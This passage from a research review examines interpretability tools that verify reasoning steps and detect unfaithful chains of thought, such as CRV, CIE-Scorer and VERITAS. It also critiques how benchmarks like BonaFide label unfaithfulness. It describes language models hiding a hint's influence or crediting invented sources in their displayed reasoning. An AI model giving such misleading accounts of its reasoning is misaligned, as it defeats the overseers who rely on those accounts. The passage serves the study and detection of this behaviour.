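The earlier graphs are more interesting because they contain signs of an error that no verifier could get from the step's text. These signs may mean that the solver's computation is already leading to a specific mistake, or only that the next step is hard. CRV still outperformed the other methods when the team compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operators, so the length of the expression doesn't fully explain the results. But the team used the later graphs for that comparison and doesn't report a baseline that uses only the position of the step.

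### Correcting two errors

The strongest evidence about the solver's own computation comes from two interventions. In the first, the solver had to evaluate (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7, and ended with 105. CRV flagged the multiplication. The team used the classifier's most important inputs to find a highly active feature in the last layer, which they associate with multiplication. When they ran the solver again up to that point and set the feature to zero, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

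In the second case, the solver had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It got 41 for the inner part, then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. This time the team strengthened a feature associated with multiplication. The solver multiplied −1 by 41 and gave the right answer, −41.

Neither a PRM score nor an edit to the text could show that changing one internal value changes what the solver does. But the paper describes only two cases and gives no success rate over many errors. It also doesn't report the effect of switching off other features, or of switching off the same feature where multiplying is correct. The feature in the first case is in the last layer, just before the output, so suppressing it may only have made the word "Multiply" less likely. That would not explain why the solver was inclined to multiply too early.

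Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument rather than a practical verifier. Training the transcoders took 32 high-end graphics processors, and CRV needs a separate graph for every reasoning step. When Shen and colleagues tried it on longer reasoning with a single 80-gigabyte processor, it ran out of memory on two of four datasets. The published results cover only one 8-billion-parameter model. The graphs describe a version of that model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so their accuracy depends on how closely the transcoders imitate the MLPs.

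Zhao's team has released its solutions with step labels, so someone could score the same steps with a PRM and check whether its scores drop at the steps CRV flags. A step that CRV flags before the solver writes it, and that the PRM scores low afterwards, would be a better candidate for a failure in the solver's computation than a step with only a low PRM score.

### Comparing the text with internal signals

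CRV predicts whether a step is correct. Two other detectors from 2026 are designed to predict whether a whole chain of thought is faithful, which is closer to the question of how the solver reached its answer.

CIE-Scorer, the detector by Shen and colleagues, saves computing time by tracing small attribution graphs from only a few tokens in each sentence. It picks tokens where the solver was uncertain and where a different token would have changed the sentence or what follows. A neural network then condenses each graph into a list of numbers, which represents the "internal" side of the sentence. The "external" side is the average of the solver's hidden states over the sentence. The detector links the sentences on each side into a network, measures how far the two networks differ, and treats a large difference as a sign of unfaithfulness.

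Both sides of the comparison come from inside the solver, although the method aims to compare the computation with the displayed text. The team also trained the detector to make the difference small for reasoning labelled faithful and large for reasoning labelled unfaithful. A large difference therefore means that a case resembles the unfaithful training examples, but it isn't independent proof that the text and the computation diverged.

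On questions from the FaithCoT-Bench benchmark, CIE-Scorer had an accuracy of 69% for logic, 78% for common misconceptions, 77% for algebra and 78% for biomedicine. In the full benchmark, 68% of the logic cases and 77% of the algebra cases are labelled "faithful", so calling every case faithful would be about as accurate on those two sets. The shares may differ in the cases Shen and colleagues tested, and their F1 scores of 61 to 80 suggest that CIE-Scorer does find unfaithful cases.

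VERITAS, the detector in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), translates hidden states into words. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how changing a hidden state in the middle of the network would affect the final layer at that token and later ones. Applying the model's ordinary output head to the result shows which words the hidden state makes the model more likely to write.

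The team divided each chain of thought into five parts and compared faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question, layer by layer. They picked out words whose directions in the hidden states matched the difference. On one benchmark, words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were more strongly present in the faithful cases. A simple classifier uses how well a new case matches these words, where it matches them, and how the match changes.

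Across five datasets, VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. The best alternatives, one based on the probability of the answer and one on hidden states, averaged about 0.65. Two small language models prompted to judge the text averaged 0.58 and 0.50.

However, most of the hidden states don't come from the solver. Wang and colleagues fed each finished text to one of two "replay" models, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 or Llama 3.1 8B, and recorded that model's hidden states. Other models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote many of the texts. In those cases, VERITAS relies on how one model responds to another model's text, so it is more like a PRM than like CRV and can't show how GPT-4o mini, for example, reached its answer.

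### How do researchers know which reasoning is unfaithful?

Both detectors need examples with known labels, which are hard to get because nobody can look up how a solver reached its answer. In FaithCoT-Bench, expert annotators labelled each case using set criteria, such as whether the reasoning seems to justify an answer chosen in advance, or isn't really connected to the question or the answer. The annotators agreed closely, but they were judging only what they could observe in the text. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued about explanations in general, such human judgements measure plausibility.

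Shen and colleagues report that the Adding Mistakes test agreed with the human labels in only 46% to 72% of cases, depending on the dataset. This suggests that the labels measure something other than whether the answer depends on the steps, though the test has its own weaknesses and doesn't prove the labels wrong. A detector that reproduces the labels well has learned to agree with the annotators, but it may not have learned how the solver works.

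BonaFide, the fifth dataset that Wang and colleagues use, has a better basis for its labels. Each question comes with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and the dataset keeps only the cases where the model gives that answer. The hint therefore probably influenced the model. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model acknowledges the hint, and as unfaithful if the model leaves the hint out or credits an invented source. Of the 1,016 cases, 87.5% are unfaithful.

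However, because the dataset keeps only answers that follow the hint, the label depends entirely on whether the solver acknowledges the hint in its text. A careful reader who knows the hint could judge that without any internal signals, so the two small judges' low scores on this dataset (0.58 and 0.43) may be due more to the limits of those models than to a lack of information in the text. BonaFide's labels also cover only one influence on the answer, so a solver could openly mention the hint and still give a false account of everything else it did.
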